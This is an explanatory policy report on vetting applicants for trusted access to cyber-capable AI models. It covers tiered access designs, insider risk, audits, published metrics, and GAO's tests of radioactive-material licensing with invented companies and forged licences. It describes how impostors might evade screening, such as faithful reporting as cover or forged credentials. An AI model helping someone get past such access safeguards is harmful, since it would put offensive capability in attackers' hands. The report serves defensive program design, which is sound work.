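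Anthropic's data retention rule shows how difficult it is to accommodate confidential work. The exemption from it covers only an organization's work on its own code, products and infrastructure, so it doesn't help a firm that tests its clients' systems. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control, which would help.

A program could let applicants choose how to earn trust. People with little evidence would accept close monitoring and narrow access, while people with confidential work would supply stronger evidence and accept outside audits. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind program already works a little like this, since it monitors the more heavily vetted tier less strictly. But impostors will pick whichever route is weaker, so each route has to be strong enough on its own.

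### A combined design for an independent researcher

A researcher who looks for flaws in open-source software in her spare time may have no employer, certificate or published credits. Her work will be public once developers have fixed the flaws, so she loses little by being monitored.

The applicant would prove her identity, which ties later applications to her, and register a security key. The company would publish a short list of qualifying evidence, and any one item would be enough for standard access. The list might include a credit that the software's developers have confirmed, a certificate that the issuer can verify, or a sponsor who maintains a well-known project and would lose access if the applicant misused hers.

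Since she has none of these, she would start in a closed workspace containing copies of open-source code. The company could see which flaws the model found there and compare them with the ones she reported to developers. An attacker who reported one flaw and kept the rest would stand out. Some honest users would also have unreported flaws, because they were busy or the model was wrong, so the company should ask users about unreported flaws before suspending them.

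After three months of confirmed reports, she would get standard defensive access outside the workspace. For anything more, such as testing a client's live server, the owner would have to confirm the job, and her access would end when the job did. This would go beyond Anthropic's current program, which limits individuals to Defense Access. If the company refused her at any stage, it would tell her which part of legitimacy she had not shown and let her appeal with new evidence.

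This design doesn't depend on how well the applicant writes. It takes months, and a patient attacker could report everything faithfully for that long. But that attacker would have helped fix a number of flaws and would get only defensive access in return.

### A combined design for a firm that wants the highest tier

For example, if a small firm that tests the control systems of power grids applies for Specialized Access, Anthropic's top tier, its evidence should come mainly from the grid operator. Anthropic would find the operator through an official registry and ask it to confirm which systems the firm may test, on what dates and with which staff. The firm's conference talks and sample reports would count for little, because the firm chose which ones to submit.

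Access would last as long as the contract. The model's tools could connect only to systems the operator had named, so a tester couldn't use them against other targets. The firm would owe a contractual penalty for misuse, and an operator that confirmed a false job would lose its own access.

Insiders are the hardest problem. If one tester in 500 would misuse the model, a team of 25, the largest Anthropic allows in this tier, has about a 5% chance of including such a person but only about a 0.1% chance of including two. Requiring two testers to approve each attack on a live system would therefore block most lone insiders, but not two people who joined the firm together to do harm.

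The firm's records would describe weaknesses in a power grid, so they would stay in storage that the firm controls. An outside auditor acceptable to the firm, the operator and the AI company would inspect a random sample of them. During the review, the firm would have access at whatever lower tier it qualified for.

Because the US government takes part in reviews for this tier, a foreign firm should be able to use a confirmation from its own country's cybersecurity agency instead of contacts in Washington. American officials might not accept that confirmation, and no application design can guarantee that they will. A two-person firm also couldn't easily afford the penalty clause or the audits. It could work on the grid as part of a larger firm's team, but it would depend on that firm to put its staff on the list.

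## How could a program tell whether it admits the right people?

An AI company that adopts one of these designs can't fully tell from its own records whether the design works. The records show how admitted users behave, but not what the refused applicants would have done with the same access. Lenders have the same problem, because they learn which borrowers default but never which of the people they turned away would have repaid.

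Anthropic can learn a little about the applicants it refuses, because it lets them keep using its public models and can see what they ask for there. But its safeguards block requests from honest testers as well as intruders, so a long list of blocked requests mostly shows that someone does security work.

### Why a clean record proves little

The number of abusers a program catches depends on how many it admits and how good it is at catching them. A program that admits 10 abusers and catches half of them reports five cases, the same as one that admits 50 and catches a tenth.

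A bad screen can even lower the rate of detected misuse. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 40 of the 50 impostors were skilled at applying. Suppose they are also better at hiding misuse, so that monitoring catches 5% of them and half of the unskilled ones. If the program admitted everybody, it would catch seven impostors, or 0.7% of its users. With the screen that rewards skill, it would catch about three among 684 users, or 0.5%. The rate of detected misuse falls by almost a third, although the impostors' share of users rises from 5% to 5.7%. The rate falls because the screen keeps out mostly unskilled impostors, who are easier to catch.

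A clean record is even weaker evidence for a small program. Project Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Suppose monitoring would catch any member that misused the model. If 1.5% of the organizations that pass such a screen would misuse it, a program with 200 members would still have a clean record about one time in 20.

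The number of abusers a program catches also changes when its detection does. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million accounts banned across the company's services in the first half of 2026. The January edition listed 1.45 million for the previous six months. Anthropic may have had more abusers, more users or better detection, and the totals aren't enough to tell these apart.

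### Invented companies and real licences

A program can measure false admissions directly by sending itself applicants it should refuse. GAO, Congress's audit office, has tested the regulators of radioactive material this way. Hospitals and construction companies need such material, but terrorists could scatter it with explosives in a "dirty bomb". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses buyers in some states, and state governments license them in the rest, which are called agreement states.

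| Year of test | Whom GAO tested | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | NRC | Licence by post after four weeks | Nobody visited |
| 2007 | An agreement state | GAO withdrew its application | The examiner said she would visit |
| 2015 | An NRC regional office | No licence | Site visit |
| 2015 | An agreement state | No licence | Site visit |
| 2015 | Another agreement state | Licence handed over during the visit | The official accepted promises |
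| 2020–2022 | Sellers of the material | Two accepted forged licences, a third order failed | Whether anyone noticed the forgery |

In the first test, the NRC examiner asked the invented company to promise to bring its machines back to its office between jobs. The company had no office, but it faxed the promise and NRC issued the licence. Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), in *Nuclear Security*, told the Senate that NRC's guidance listed 12 checks, such as searching the internet for the company, and that examiners could skip them if nothing seemed suspicious. Two suppliers then accepted an altered copy of the licence and agreed to sell the company more machines than NRC had approved. NRC suspended its licensing program when it learned of the test.

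GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes the second round. Investigators leased empty premises for three invented companies and deliberately did nothing to make them look like businesses. One regulator asked questions the investigators struggled to answer and couldn't confirm the safety officer's work history, which GAO had made up. Another wanted to "see everything that is in place right before you go into business". The third accepted promises to build storage and hire staff later, and issued a licence. According to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, that state later found that its reviewer had not followed all its procedures, and revoked the licence.

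The state that issued the licence had the longest and most detailed application form of the three. NRC had also rated it satisfactory in its latest review, while one of the regulators that refused had recently been under special supervision because of problems with its licensing staff. An outsider could not have predicted from the form or the rating which regulator GAO could fool. The visits worked when officials treated the empty room as evidence and asked about it.

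GAO's tests also found a weakness that better screening would not have fixed. In 2016, GAO recommended that sellers of moderately dangerous quantities of radioactive material confirm each buyer's licence with the regulator. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* explains that sellers still didn't have to do this when GAO set up five shell companies with forged licences. Investigators used the forgeries to buy material, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022). GAO was still asking Congress to require stronger checks in a 2024 report with the same title. An AI company should likewise test whether someone it never admitted can use a member's access.

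No AI company seems to have published a test of this kind of its own access program. Such a test would be less risky than GAO's, because the company can authorize it and the testers can stop as soon as they are admitted. But the company can't copy the site visit exactly, because a real security firm may have no office. Reviewers would have to ask about the firm's past jobs and speak to its clients.

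### How many test applications are enough?

GAO wanted to find out whether the system could fail, and getting one licence in three attempts showed that it could. That result is weak evidence of how often the system fails, because a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91% could plausibly produce it. An AI company that wants to know whether its screen admits 5% of impostors or 20% needs more than three attempts. The table shows the chance of reaching the wrong conclusion if the company decides beforehand how many admissions count as a failure.

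| Test applications | Screen fails if this many get in | Chance that a 5% screen fails | Chance that a 20% screen passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 or more | 14% | 51% |
| 14 | 1 or more | 51% | 4% |
| 27 | 4 or more | 4% | 18% |
| 38 | 5 or more | 4% | 10% |

With 14 attempts, a program will usually detect the bad screen, but half the time it will also wrongly judge the good one to be bad. With 38, both mistakes are fairly unlikely. A program with thousands of applicants could manage 38 attempts, but they would be a burden on a tier where each review takes weeks.

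The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Sending 38 versions of the same invented firm would mostly test one story, and if a single reviewer read them all, the result might not apply to other reviewers. The result also applies only to the kind of impostor the testers imitate. GAO's empty rooms were easy to recognize as fake, so a determined criminal would probably do better than GAO did. Tests with invented firms also don't show how a program handles a dishonest employee of a real company.

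### Admitting some people the program would refuse

To measure false refusals, a company has to admit some people it would otherwise turn away. It could admit a random one in ten of the applicants who narrowly miss its lowest tier and monitor them like its other users. The selection has to be random because staff would pick the applicants who looked best. Unlike a lottery for scarce places, this is meant to gather information, so the company can stop once it has enough.

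Suppose 1,000 applicants narrowly miss the bar in a year and the company admits 100 of them. If 70 have a record of plainly legitimate work six months later, the company can estimate that between about 610 and 790 of the 1,000 would have been good members. That would be a strong reason to lower the bar. The estimate does not cover applicants the company refused for serious reasons, such as a false identity, and would never admit for an experiment.

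Random admission is much worse at measuring harm, because harm is rare. If 1% of ordinary members misuse their access and 3% of the randomly admitted ones do, a company would need about 770 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If monitoring catches only one abuser in five, the company would need about 3,900 in each group.

The harm from admitting doubtful applicants depends on what the lowest tier unlocks. Admitting a few to OpenAI's Daybreak Blue should do little damage, but Anthropic's Defense Access would give an attacker more help.

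OpenAI may already have run something similar by accident. If the verification fault in August let people in without a proper check, their conduct before OpenAI removed them would show how unscreened users behave. OpenAI hasn't said how many accounts were involved or whether it compared them with other accounts.

### Reviewing the same file twice

A cheaper method is to have a second team review some decided cases without knowing the first team's decisions. The sample should include both approved and refused applicants, or the second team will guess that every applicant was refused. If the teams often disagree, decisions depend heavily on who reads the application, as they did for the NIH proposals.

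Agreement between the two review teams is less reassuring, because both may like the same things. A company could remove the applicant's own description and show the second team only the hard evidence. If the second team approves many clumsily written applications that the first team refused, the writing probably affected the first team's decisions. With the applicant's consent, the company could also give different reviewers a plain and a polished version of the same application.

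A company can also compare approval rates for different kinds of applicants, such as solo researchers and firms, or people in different countries. A gap may reflect real differences in risk rather than a mistake, so it helps to compare how often admitted members of each group are later suspended for misuse. If solo researchers are admitted half as often as firms but suspended far less often once admitted, the bar for them is probably too high. This is only a rough guide because it compares the average admitted member of each group, while lowering the bar would admit the people just below it.

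### Does polish predict anything?

The most direct way to check whether a program selects for skill at applying is to score how polished each application is, hide the scores from reviewers, and later compare them with what members did. The company could count suspensions and useful work, such as flaws that developers confirmed and fixed. If polish predicts neither, reviewers should ignore it.

But looking only at admitted members can mislead. A person who wrote a clumsy application probably got in because her evidence was strong, while a fluent writer may have got in with weaker evidence. Among members, clumsy writers will then look more trustworthy than fluent ones, even if writing and honesty are unrelated among all applicants. A company that acted on this pattern would penalize good writing for no reason. The randomly admitted group avoids this distortion if the company draws it from everyone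 it would consider admitting, including applicants who would have passed the screening, because writing then plays no part in who gets in.

The scores should come from the first version of each application. If members learn that the company values reported flaws, some will report trivial ones, and the measure of useful work will become as easy to game as the application.

### What a program could publish

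Much of this information would be useful to honest applicants and of little use to impostors.

| Figure | What outsiders could learn | Help to an impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Applications and approvals in each tier | Whether refusal is common | Little |
| Refusals for identity, purpose or account security | What applicants most often fail to show | Little, as broad totals |
| Appeals and successful appeals | How often the first decision was wrong | Little |
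| Members removed, with the reason | Whether misuse or paperwork ends most memberships | Little, without details of detection |
| Test applications sent and admitted | How often the screen admits the impostors it was tested on | Some, unless the company fixes the weakness first |
| Approval rates for each kind of evidence | What reviewers find convincing | A lot, because it shows what to imitate |

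The reasons for removal matter because companies remove honest members too. OpenAI's individual members had until October 1, 2026 to register a physical security key or lose access. A count of that month's removals without the reasons could look like a crackdown on attackers, even if many of those removed had only failed to register a key.

Anthropic already publishes figures like these for its ordinary accounts. In the first half of 2026 it received 398,000 appeals against bans and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number appealed. These figures can't give the overall error rate because they leave out wrongly banned people who never appealed, but they show that a company can publish its reversals without revealing how it detects abuse. The same page has no figures for the Cyber Verification Program, and that gap matters more as Anthropic admits more organizations. In *Expanding Project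 Glasswing*, Anthropic said it intended to offer Mythos-class models to many more organizations through that program.

OpenAI mostly publishes the names of organizations it has admitted. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first organizations in its program in April, and *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) named 16 partner firms in August, including Accenture and CrowdStrike. Customers can use these lists to check a security firm's claim to be a partner, but the lists don't cover the firms OpenAI refused. Well-known partners are also the least likely to raise doubts about OpenAI's judgment.

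Outside auditors could examine what a company can't safely publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts with access to confidential information verify AI companies' safety claims, including claims about misuse. For an access program, auditors could send the test applications themselves, read a sample of refused files and publish the error rates without the evidence behind them. They would need to be financially independent of the company, since a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one.

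Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, which would happen soon for these programs.
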